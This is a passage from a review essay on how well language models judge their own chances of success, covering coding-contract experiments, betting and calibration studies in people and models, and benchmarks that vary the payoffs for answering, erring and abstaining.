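The reward and the penalty were $1 in every contract, so the experiment can't show whether models respond to the size of the stakes. The ninth contract had the same terms as the first, but by then the model had a record of successes and failures, and that experience caused the fall in acceptance. A model that ignored the dollar amounts and responded only to whether its code had been correct could have behaved the same way. There was also no version without a payoff, so it is unclear how many contracts the models would have declined simply because the tasks looked hard.

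The effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of the instructions. Sonnet 3.5 may have learned from its failures that its estimates were too high, or it may have followed the prompt, which told it to be more judicious after a failure. Either way, its acceptance rate would fall and its profit could rise, because a stricter cut-off can make money for a model whose confidence is somewhat informative. I would be more impressed by a model that reached the right level of caution without being told which way to move.

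Repeating the experiment without that instruction would help to separate the two explanations, as would withholding the outcomes. The existing data could also help, because the first eight tasks include anywhere from zero to eight unsolvable ones across the 512 sequences. If failures cause the caution, a model should accept the ninth contract less often after many failures than after few, whereas the number of failures should make little difference if the model becomes more cautious as the reminders accumulate.

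The models may have looked worse than they are because they could not reason through a task before judging it. The prompt told them to think very carefully, but the reply had to consist of a percentage and a decision in a fixed format, and the researchers had turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it. The models also had to write the code without reasoning first, which is not how people usually use them. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with tasks too long for a model to finish in its hidden reasoning, so that the reasoning could be left on.

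The forum post also raises the possibility that hard and easy BigCodeBench tasks look alike, in which case even an expert might not be much better at telling them apart. Without results from human programmers, it is hard to tell whether a low AUROC reflects poor self-knowledge or uninformative task descriptions.

The choice of tasks is also a limitation because it left out the 676 tasks that some models could do and others couldn't. A model could judge the remaining tasks from a general sense of which tasks are hard for language models, but for these 676 it would need to know about its own abilities. An evaluator could test for this self-knowledge by asking one model to predict another's results on the 676 tasks and comparing those predictions with the other model's predictions about itself.

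### Longer tasks and newer models

Barkan and colleagues ran two other experiments, in which models gave estimates but were offered no contracts. One used all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. Every model was overconfident, and most had an AUROC better than chance. Overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The other experiment used 499 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and allowed the reasoning models to reason. Ten models gave a new estimate after each tool call, up to a limit of 70 calls. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, which suggests that turning off reasoning was not the main cause of the overconfidence in the contract experiment.

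Confidence can fall during a task. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of each model watch the first work and estimate its chance of success. With Claude Opus 4.5, the observer's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. The estimate fell for successful and unsuccessful attempts alike, so the drop was of little use for deciding which attempts to stop.

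Later work on newer models has mostly tested estimates, with researchers applying the cut-off as in the forum post. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models for their chance of completing each of 93 software-repair tasks, then converted the estimates into bids in a simulated auction with a $2 penalty for failure. Each bid was the lowest payment at which the model would expect to break even:

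(running cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p.

Ignoring the running cost, a model that estimates its chance of success at 80% needs a payment of 50 cents to break even, and one that estimates 63% needs about $1.17. The payments offered were random amounts up to $1. GPT-5.2 completed 81% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 63% and it won only 5% of its auctions. Gemini 3 Pro completed the same share of tasks, with an average estimate of 93%, and won 85% of its auctions.

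So not all models are overconfident, and when most tasks are solvable, an underconfident model can miss rewards by declining tasks it could have done. Some of GPT-5.2's caution may have come from how the question was asked. The prompt described the task, but the model made its attempts with a command line, feedback from tests and room for revision, which all made success more likely.

Fradkin and Krishnan also tried giving the models a summary of their past results on other tasks. This raised the models' average estimated chance of success from 73% to 81%, close to the actual success rate of 79%. But the models learned little about which tasks they would fail, and their estimates for individual tasks were still slightly less accurate than using the average success rate for every task. Their average profit in the simulated auctions barely changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task.

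Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, found a similar gap between overall and specific knowledge in 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered 50 questions per session across various school and professional subjects, and a simulated user gave feedback that was sometimes wrong or missing. The model then estimated its accuracy in each subject. For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were less accurate than those made without the session history. GPT-5.5's average error was about 14 percentage points without the history and 16 with it, but fell to about 1 point when the model was given a complete and correct record of which answers were right. The outcomes in the contract experiment were also accurate, so unreliable feedback can't explain why GPT-4.1 learned so little from them.

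Whether models overrate or underrate themselves now seems to depend on the model. In *AgentTime* (2026), models scored their own finished work on large programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently rated itself too high, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that earned less than 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. Because the models were judging completed work, these results don't show how either would respond to an offer made before the task.

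*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, before it tried them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, so they contained useful information about which conjectures the model could solve. But every estimate was at least 50%. At the contract experiment's prices, a model that relied on these estimates would have accepted all 87 and lost $69. With a cut-off of 80%, it would have accepted nine, solved three and lost $3, which is still worse than declining all 87.

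## Money in the wording and bets of chosen size

In the coding contracts the payoff was always a dollar, and the model could only accept or decline. An evaluator could instead offer points or an invented currency, and could let the model choose how much to stake. The size of the stake might show how confident the model is, and not only whether it rates the offer as worth taking. Psychologists used bets this way to study people well before anyone tried them on language models.

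### Bets on one's own judgement

In post-decision wagering, a person makes a judgement and then bets on whether it was right. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, used it to look for knowledge that people have without being aware of it. One participant, GY, had blindsight, so he could make accurate judgements about objects in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. After correct judgements about that part of the field, he placed the higher of two bets only 48% of the time. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he didn't know he was right.

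Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for preferring bets to confidence ratings. Money gives people a motive to reveal what they know, and a bet avoids the problem that "8 out of 10" may mean different things to different people.

The argument depends on what a low bet implies. If a person stakes s at even odds and has probability p of being right, the average gain is

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

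Average winnings grow with the size of the bet, s, whenever the probability of being right, p, is above 0.5. Someone trying to maximize them would therefore place the highest bet at 51% confidence as well as at 99%, and would bet low only when they thought they were guessing. The size of their bet would reveal no more than a yes or no answer to whether they thought they were guessing.

### Loss aversion and a bet without losses

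Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher objected in 2008 that people may bet low simply because they dislike losing. Someone who counts losses double, like the imaginary model that declined a contract with a 60% chance of success, would place the lowest bet allowed when 60% sure and appear to be guessing.

In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010), 13 people saw a string of letters very briefly and judged whether it was a word. They then bet either 50p or a larger sum, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. As the larger sum grew, people chose it less often after correct judgements, although their judgements were just as accurate. In the model that fitted their bets best, losses weighed 2.7 times as much as gains on average. For the most part, people bet more cautiously whether they were right or wrong, and their bets separated right judgements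 from wrong ones about as well as before. On the hardest trials, though, this separation fell by almost half between the £1 and £10 blocks.

Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared bets directly with verbal confidence ratings. Students memorized strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. One group bet one or two sweets on each judgement, and another said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher on high bets than on low ones, and 15 points higher on "sure" than on "guess". The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the results rule out any large advantage for betting. Students in the betting group bet low 63% of the time, while those giving verbal ratings said they were guessing 46% of the time.

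Dienes and Seth also asked most of the students what they would pay for a lottery ticket, to measure risk aversion. The bets of the more risk-averse students separated right from wrong judgements less well, but verbal confidence showed no such pattern.

Their improved method, no-loss gambling, removes the possibility of losing. After judging each string, the student picked one of two face-down cards, one of which was worth a sweet. The student then chose whether to bet on the judgement or the card, and won a sweet if that bet was right. Since the card had an even chance of winning, a student should back their judgement whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, however much they dislike losing. The students' judgements were right 75% of the time when they backed them and 58% of the time when they chose the card. Risk aversion made no detectable difference.

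An evaluator could offer a language model the same choice. The prompt would offer either a prize for a correct answer or a random draw that wins the same prize with a stated probability, such as 0.7. At 0.7, the model should answer only if it estimates that it has a better than 70% chance of being correct. If abstaining earned a fixed credit instead, a risk-averse model might choose a certain 0.7 points over an uncertain 1. The draw avoids this problem because it is uncertain too, so the model's choices would depend on its beliefs and not on its attitude to risk, provided that it treated the offer as real.

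Ordinary bets can still be useful despite loss aversion. Persaud accepts that the results depend on how people value money, and suggests control experiments that compare each person with themselves. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* used separate measurements of each person's risk aversion to predict their bets, and found that risk aversion explained some but not all of the effect. Recent results can also affect bets. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, people bet more after a run of losses, although their stated confidence did not rise.

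An evaluator of language models only needs to know whether a model bets more on the answers it gets right, and can leave aside the dispute over whether bets can measure consciousness. Dienes and Seth note that simple machine-learning programs can learn to bet well without being conscious.

### Models betting on other models

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, let language models choose how much to bet on whether other models had answered correctly. Six models first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then read each question with a short description of each of the six, and predicted whether each one had got it right. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the forecasters learned the results after each round.

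Each forecaster did this three times with a plain prompt and three times with a betting prompt. The betting prompt gave it a million "LLMCoin", an invented currency, and told it to stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. The total staked in a round could not exceed its balance. The larger bets were more often right:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
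| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Betting had less effect on accuracy. The forecasters were right 81.5% of the time with the betting prompt and 79.1% with the plain one, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = .089). Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points over the rounds with betting and by 3 without it, a statistically significant difference. The betting forecasters gained more partly because they started lower, 4 points behind in the first round, but they were 5 points ahead by the last.

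Todasco concludes that the main benefit of betting is that it makes confidence visible. The 99% figure is striking, but some of the pattern in the table could have arisen even if forecasters could not tell which predictions were safer, because balances and accuracy both grew over time. The average balance rose from 1 million coins in the first round to about 4.3 million at the start of the last, while accuracy rose from 75% to 87%.

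Suppose a forecaster with an average balance spread 90% of it evenly over the 150 predictions in each round. Its stake per prediction would be roughly 6,000 coins in the first round, 9,000 in the second, 15,000 in the third and 25,000 in the fourth. At the forecasters' actual accuracy in each round, its bets of 1,001 to 10,000 coins would be right 77% of the time and its bets of 10,001 to 40,000 coins 86% of the time. The forecasters' real bets in those ranges were right 76% and 89% of the time. In the first round of one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction. Those 150 bets are among the 871 smallest, and they give no indication of which predictions Qwen trusted.

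Growing balances can't explain the largest bets, because no betting run was right more than 89.3% of the time in any round. The forecasters must have placed those bets on safer predictions, but they could have found these just by knowing which models were strong. Four of the six models got between 90% and 97% of the questions right, while Claude 3 Haiku got 38% and Gemma 2 2B got 22%. A forecaster that ignored the questions and always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time, better than the average under either prompt. Much of the improvement between rounds may have come from learning this rule. The forecasters expected the two weak models to succeed about 30% of the time with the betting prompt, compared with 48% with the plain prompt.

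Forecasters can place these bets without knowing how likely they are to answer correctly themselves. To bet that a model with 2 billion parameters will fail to recognize a large prime, a forecaster needs only a rough idea of what small models can do. Todasco chose forecasters from different companies than the six models, to reduce the risk of inside knowledge. The bets therefore can't show whether a model would stake more on its own correct answers.

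The pilot also can't show that stakes are more informative than stated percentages, because the plain prompt asked only for a yes or no. The plain prompt addressed a "careful forecaster" who should make as many correct predictions as possible, while the betting prompt addressed an "expert gambler" who hoped to earn a lot of LLMCoin. Any effect on accuracy could therefore come from the role, the goal, the running balance or the need to choose a stake.

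Even with bets on its own answers, a model's stakes would reflect its attitude to risk as well as its confidence. Todasco compares Qwen's style to the Kelly rule, under which a gambler stakes more of their money the larger their advantage. For a single bet at even odds, the rule chooses the share f that maximizes

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which gives f = 2p − 1, or 20% of the balance at p = 0.6 and 80% at p = 0.9. Stakes rise smoothly with confidence here only because the gambler maximizes the logarithm of their wealth, which is a form of risk aversion. A more cautious gambler with the same beliefs would stake less. Todasco's limit on total stakes gives even a risk-neutral forecaster a reason to rank its predictions, since a million coins pays for only ten bets of the maximum size, but such a forecaster would put nearly everything on its ten safest predictions and almost nothing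 on the rest.

### Scores that depend on confidence

Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, did have models stake points on their own answers, by making the score depend on stated confidence. They adapted a game that, according to *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, its designers created in 2012 to train people to match their confidence to their success rate. The model answers a question with two options, gives a confidence from 50% to 99%, and gains or loses points under one of two rules:

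| Confidence | Correct (both rules) | Wrong, symmetric rule | Wrong, exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −26 | −32 |
| 70% | +49 | −49 | −74 |
| 80% | +68 | −68 | −132 |
| 90% | +85 | −85 | −232 |
| 99% | +99 | −99 | −564 |

Under the exponential rule, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by reporting 70%, which scores 12 points on average, compared with −10 for reporting 90% and −100 for 99%. The symmetric rule is an even-odds bet, so the same model averages 20 points by reporting 70% and 40 by reporting 99%. Any model that estimates its chance of being right at above 50% therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting 99%. Yet the prompt included instructions both to maximize the score and to report confidence honestly.

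Fang and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. After each answer in the game, the researchers showed the model its score, its accuracy so far, its average confidence and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident". They then gave it a summary of the game and asked it new questions from two standard test sets, MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) and TriviaQA. They compared its confidence on these questions before and after the game.

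Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell for every model on both test sets. The average fall was 0.07 after games with the symmetric rule and 0.09 after games with the exponential one. If the models had learned to maximize their scores and carried that habit over to the new questions, the symmetric rule should have made them more overconfident. It helped almost as much as the exponential rule, so the scoring incentive probably didn't cause the improvement. The models had also read that they were overconfident and by how much, and they could lower their confidence in response without considering the points. A version of the game with the same feedback and no scores would test this explanation.

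The game led to less improvement in the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this ability, rose in six of the eight combinations of model and test set under each rule and fell in the other two. The largest gain was from 0.52 to 0.59, for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, and the largest loss was from 0.68 to 0.62, for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for every model.

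The models also remained very overconfident on the harder questions. After the exponential game, Llama 3.1 8B got 28% of the MMLU-Pro questions right with a calibration error of 0.54, which implies an average confidence of around 80%. It would still answer far too often if it relied on its own confidence to choose between answering and abstaining, with one point for a correct answer and minus one for an error. Fang and colleagues did not offer that choice, and the closest option in their game was a confidence of 50%, which scored zero whether or not the answer was right.

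### Offers of pay and praise

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested the promise of money more directly. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. These included adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. In one prompt they promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and in another they stated that there was no payment. They used each prompt with and without a sentence telling the model that it was a human participant in an experiment. They also used a neutral prompt that mentioned neither money nor people.

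Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts. With 3,680 answers per prompt, a general improvement of more than a few percentage points would probably have been visible. The models also had room to improve, since they solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles under the neutral prompt.

Belotti and colleagues attribute the result to language models having no effort to increase, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That is too simple for models that reason before answering, which can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning. In this experiment, however, the researchers set reasoning effort to high wherever it was adjustable and limited every reply to 2,048 tokens, so the models had little room to reason for longer when offered money.

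The result is also weak evidence about declining, because the models had to answer every question and there was no penalty for errors. A payoff that can't make a model better at Sudoku might still change whether it attempts the puzzle, because that choice is about risk and doesn't depend on extra effort.

Some evidence suggests that wording can change a model's caution even when no payoff is offered. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic and calendar problems with one of two prompts. One praised caution and encouraged the model to hedge if it was uncertain, while the other praised confident, concise answers. The researchers ran each prompt 24 times at each of two reasoning settings, medium and high.

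The model hedged in three or four of every 24 runs when the prompt praised caution, and in one of every 24 when it praised confidence. Ahmed and colleagues counted four confident wrong answers with the cautious prompt and eight with the confident one. Accuracy was identical at medium reasoning. At high reasoning it was 79% with the cautious prompt and 67% with the confident one, a difference of only three runs (19 correct against 16). These numbers are too small to establish the size of any effect, but the direction of the differences is still a reason for care with prompts like the coding contract's, which put a request for caution next to the payoff.

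None of these studies isolates the effect of calling the payoff money. Belotti and colleagues varied the promise of money but didn't let models abstain, and Todasco introduced an invented currency together with a new role and a new goal. Barkan and colleagues offered dollars and Zong and colleagues used a numerical payoff with no currency, but their tasks, models and instructions also differed, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect either. Research on people offers only a loose hint. In Dienes and Seth's experiment, students' bets of one or two sweets separated right from wrong judgements about as well as bets of £1 or £2 had in the experiments by Persaud and colleagues. To test the effect in language models, an evaluator would need to give the same model the same questions with the same numbers, once in dollars and once in points, and compare how often it abstains and how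 accurate it is when it answers.

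## Experiments that vary the stated payoffs on exam-style questions

Exam questions make it easier to isolate the effect of the payoffs, because an evaluator can ask a model the same question many times and change only the numbers in the scoring rule. Four groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Three found that the penalty had little effect on most models' behavior. The fourth found a clearer effect, mainly when the prompt offered points for abstaining.

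### Refusing a gamble and refusing a question

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four-option multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology). The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the model to score as high as possible. A refusal always earned zero. The model wrote out its reasoning, then gave a letter from A to D, or N to refuse.

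As a control, the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble. The model may open one of four identical boxes, one of which holds a prize, or leave them all closed. The chance of winning is 25% whichever box it opens, so the model needs only arithmetic to decide, not knowledge of its own abilities. Each prompt yields only one decision, so they wrote 100 versions, some with doors, curtains or playing cards instead of boxes.

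Three of the six models they tested refused these shares of the GPQA questions and the gambles:

| Right / wrong | Break-even probability | GPT-4o, GPQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPQA | All three, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 1 | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |
| +1 / −8 | 0.89 | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| +1 / −4 | 0.80 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| +4 / −1 | 0.20 | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
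| +8 / −1 | 0.11 | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
| +1 / 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

In the top row, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one costs a point, so answering can never beat refusing, however confident the model is. GPT-4o still answered 93% of the questions under these payoffs, which overconfidence can't explain. Overconfidence could explain a low refusal rate at +1/−8, where a model that is 95% sure should answer. In the bottom three rows, even a random guess is worth more than a refusal, so the ideal refusal rate is zero.

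Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about expected value but fail to do so when they also have to answer a question and judge their confidence. A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, submitted anonymously to ICLR 2026, adds some direct evidence. The researchers read 100 samples of the models' reasoning on GPQA and found expected-value calculations in only four, all of them correct. They found such calculations in 95 of 100 samples from the gamble. One model declined a question at +1/−8 because it judged that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although it had put its confidence at 95%. At that confidence, answering would have been worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.55 points on average.

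The later version reports the same scores but describes the models slightly more favourably, noting that refusals rise overall with the penalty. This is accurate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but refusals barely changed for the other two models.

The gamble also looks like a textbook probability puzzle, which prompts a calculation, while an exam question prompts an answer. The models may simply have a strong habit of answering exam questions, which would produce the same results even if they had no difficulty combining skills.

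### Splitting the decision into separate prompts

To help the models combine these skills, Wu and colleagues split the task into three prompts. In the first, they asked the question without mentioning points. In the second, they showed the model its chosen letter and asked for its confidence. In the third, they showed it the letter, the confidence and the payoffs, and asked whether to submit the answer.

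At +1/−8, running the three steps as separate prompts raised the six models' average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. The average was −3.66 with no payoffs in the prompt and no option to refuse, so stating the payoffs had helped very little. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt gave −3.43, which suggests that separating the steps mattered more than the instructions themselves. Two reasoning models also improved, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23.

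All of these scores are below zero, though, and a model that refused every question would have scored zero. A rise from −3.47 to −1.31 could come from refusing more questions of every kind. GPT-4o's results on GPQA look like an example. With separate prompts, it scored −1.12 at +1/−4 but −0.05 at +1/−8, where the penalty was harsher. The payoffs appeared only in the third prompt, so its answers and confidence should have been much the same in both cases. A likely explanation is that it gave many answers a confidence between 80% and 89%, which is high enough to submit them at the lower penalty but not at the higher one.

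Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals under the single prompt also show little sign of tracking which questions it would get wrong. When it had to answer every GPQA question, it got about 57% right, which gives −2.89 points per question at +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one. Refusing a random 22% of the questions would have raised that to about −2.25. Its actual score averaged −2.50 over three wordings of the prompt and was −2.17 with the best one, so its choices were at most slightly better than random.

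The easier test sets provide better evidence, because random refusals can move a score towards zero but not past it. On MMLU at +1/−8, GPT-4o scored −0.12 when it answered everything and 0.33 with separate prompts, so it must have refused mostly questions that it would have got wrong. On MedQA its score rose from 0.15 to 0.48, whereas random refusals would have lowered it. GPT-4o therefore had useful information about its chances on these questions, but it made almost no use of that information with the single prompt, scoring −0.08 on MMLU and 0.16 on MedQA.

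Separate prompts lowered scores somewhat when the penalties were low. At +4/−1, the average GPQA score was 0.30, compared with 0.35 when the models had no option to refuse, because they still refused questions on which guessing would have raised their expected score. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering the option to refuse in such cases.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi and colleagues used much larger penalties. Before training their own models, they tested how eleven existing ones responded to a penalty stated in the prompt. These included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Kimi K2. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, giving break-even probabilities of 0.5, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99. A control prompt offered "I don't know" without mentioning points. The questions came from MedQA, GPQA and GSM8K,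 a set of school-level mathematics problems.

On MedQA, no model abstained on any question at any penalty. Eleven models answered 1,273 questions under each of five prompts, giving about 70,000 answers, of which between 6% and 36% were wrong depending on the model and prompt. Answering every question can be reasonable when the penalty is low. At a penalty of 5, a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages 0.94 − 5 × 0.06, or 0.64 points per question, and it would gain by abstaining only if it could pick out the doubtful questions. At a penalty of 100, the same model loses about 5 points per question, and it would have to be at least 99% sure of every answer to justify answering them all.

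GSM8K results were similar, with abstention close to zero throughout. On GPQA, several models abstained more often under the penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the 448 questions in the control (about 22) and 20.8% at a penalty of 100 (about 93). DeepSeek-V3's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. The GPQA results suggest a weaker conclusion, since GPT-4o abstained four times as often when the prompt stated a large penalty. The researchers attribute the difference in abstention between test sets to difficulty, because the models got between 24% and 74% of GPQA right, compared with 85% to 96% of GSM8K. But some models got a third of MedQA wrong and still never abstained. The researchers also didn't ask for a best guess after "I don't know", so it is unclear whether GPT-4o would have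 missed the extra questions it declined.

Some models' written reasoning included abstaining as an option. In one GSM8K problem, Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah, Adrien's salary then rose by 40% from $40,000, and both salaries "increased simultaneously". The task is to find the new total. With a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem gives no figure for Lylah's raise. It called abstaining the safest choice and wrote "I don't know", but then answered $99,076.92.

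The researchers present this as a wrong answer that the model could have avoided. But if both salaries rose by 40%, the new total is 1.4 × ($40,000 + $40,000/1.3), or $99,076.92, so the official answer may be wrong instead. On a test set where models get over 90% right, faulty official answers can make up a noticeable part of the remaining errors, and self-knowledge would not help a model predict them.

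In the other published example, DeepSeek-R1 abstained at a penalty of 25. The question asks for the total number of kittens when a family has adopted 7, one of its cats has had three times as many, and another has had 12. R1 treated the question as possibly ambiguous, although the natural reading gives 40. A high penalty can therefore make a model look for reasons to doubt a question, which may lead it to abstain when it would have answered correctly.

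### Acting on the model's confidence from outside

A model may answer every question because the penalty doesn't affect its decisions, or because it estimates that nearly all its answers are correct. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence figure with each answer. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, along with 128 each from GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

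As the penalty rose, the models' abstention rates and stated confidence both stayed nearly flat. Confidence should stay flat, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. But the models didn't use their confidence to decide when to abstain.

The researchers then worked out what each model would have scored if it had applied the break-even rule to its stated confidence. They divided each score by 1 plus the penalty to make different penalties comparable, so an error costs almost a full point at high penalties and a right answer earns very little. These are the averages for two models at penalties of 10 or more:

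| Model and test set | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score from the break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, HLE | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini, HLE | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA Diamond | 68% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 86% | −0.181 | 0.007 |

GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond is the clearest case of a model's decisions not following its stated confidence. Its stated confidence was fairly accurate, with a calibration error of 0.09. At a penalty of 10, it should have answered only when it was at least 91% confident, and its confidence averaged 68%. It answered almost every question it should have declined, so its decisions matched this rule on only 0.5% of the questions.

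The size of the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Abstaining on every question scores zero, and the rule brought GPT-5-nano to −0.004 on HLE mostly by making it abstain on nearly everything. None of the ten models scored above zero on HLE at these penalties, even with the rule. GPT-5-mini's 0.007 on GPQA Diamond is tiny but more meaningful, because a score above zero requires the remaining answers to be right often enough to cover the penalty. (At a penalty of 10, a perfect score is only 1/11, or 0.09.)

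How well the rule works also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence averaged 85% on HLE, and the rule raised its score only from −0.775 to −0.462. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on GSM8K, and the rule lowered its score slightly across all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425, by rejecting correct answers.

One objection to the experiment is that the prompt pushed models towards answering. The scoring rule was followed by an instruction to "provide your best answer in your own words" and give a confidence level, and abstaining appeared only as one of the scores. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, which added an instruction to abstain if this confidence was too low. Abstention rates hardly changed. This answers much of the objection, although the second prompt still included the request for a best answer.

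### A second answer after each abstention

When a single prompt lets a model abstain, the evaluator usually doesn't find out what the model would have answered. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using separate prompts, so the model answered before deciding whether to submit. Zong and colleagues had the model give its best guess after every "I don't know". Their main test set was PopQA, which has 14,267 short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

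They summarize the results with a measure called J:

J = (share of would-be errors that the model abstained on) − (share of would-be correct answers that it abstained on).

J is 1 for a model that abstains on exactly the questions it would have got wrong, and about 0 for one that abstains at random. When the model can only answer or abstain, AUROC equals (1 + J)/2.

With the full prompt, called I-CALM, GPT-5 mini abstained on 44% of the questions. About 80% of its guesses on those questions were wrong, compared with 36% of the answers it gave willingly. Abstaining avoided 64% of the errors it would have made and lost 19% of the correct answers it would have given, so J was 0.44. If the model had declined at random, or only because of the prompt's tone, the error rate would have been about the same in both groups.

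The guesses are a reasonable stand-in for the answers the model would otherwise have given. When GPT-5 mini was simply asked the questions, 53% of its answers were wrong, compared with 55% under I-CALM with the guesses included. However, asking for guesses may have made abstaining more attractive. The prompt told the model to follow "I don't know" with its best guess in the same reply, so it could abstain and still give an answer.

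J is also a weak measure for comparing prompts, because a prompt can raise it by making a model abstain more often, without making the model any better at choosing which questions to decline. A model that abstains on 12% of questions must have a low J however well it chooses, because it can't avoid many of its errors.

### Credit for abstaining and penalties for errors

Zong and colleagues varied the error penalty and the credit for abstaining separately. In these prompts GPT-5 mini also gave its confidence but received no other guidance about caution:

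| Right / wrong / abstain | Break-even probability | Questions answered | Answers wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / 0 / not stated | 0 | 88% | 50% | 0.16 |
| +1 / −1 / not stated | 0.5 | 85% | 49% | 0.21 |
| +1 / 0 / +0.4 | 0.4 | 76% | 45% | 0.30 |
| +1 / 0 / +0.8 | 0.8 | 74% | 44% | 0.35 |
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.7 | 69% | 42% | 0.38 |
| +1 / −1 / +0.8 | 0.9 | 65% | 40% | 0.42 |

(The break-even probabilities in the first two rows assume that abstaining earns nothing.)

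Adding a one-point penalty for wrong answers reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered by 3 percentage points, while adding a 0.4-point credit for declining reduced it by 11. A model that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the break-even probability would have declined more often under the penalty, which raises that probability to 0.5, than under the credit, which raises it to 0.4.

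The size of the credit mattered much less than its presence. A credit of 0.2 was enough to reduce the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered to 77%. The share was 76% with a credit of 0.4 and 74% with 0.8, even though doubling the credit doubles the break-even probability when errors carry no penalty. The sentence about credit may have worked mainly by telling the model that "I don't know" earns points. The prompts without credit also allowed "I don't know" but didn't list a payoff for it.

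More extreme numbers show the same imbalance. The starting payoffs were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. When the penalty was raised to 100 points, GPT-5 mini still answered about 69% of the questions, although the break-even probability rose from 0.7 to 0.99. Raising the credit for abstaining to 40 points had a large effect, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions. It should have answered none, because abstaining was worth 40 times as much as a right answer.

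Zong and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the break-even probability unchanged. GPT-5 mini's behaviour changed little, as we would expect from a rational responder but also from a model that is largely insensitive to the payoffs.

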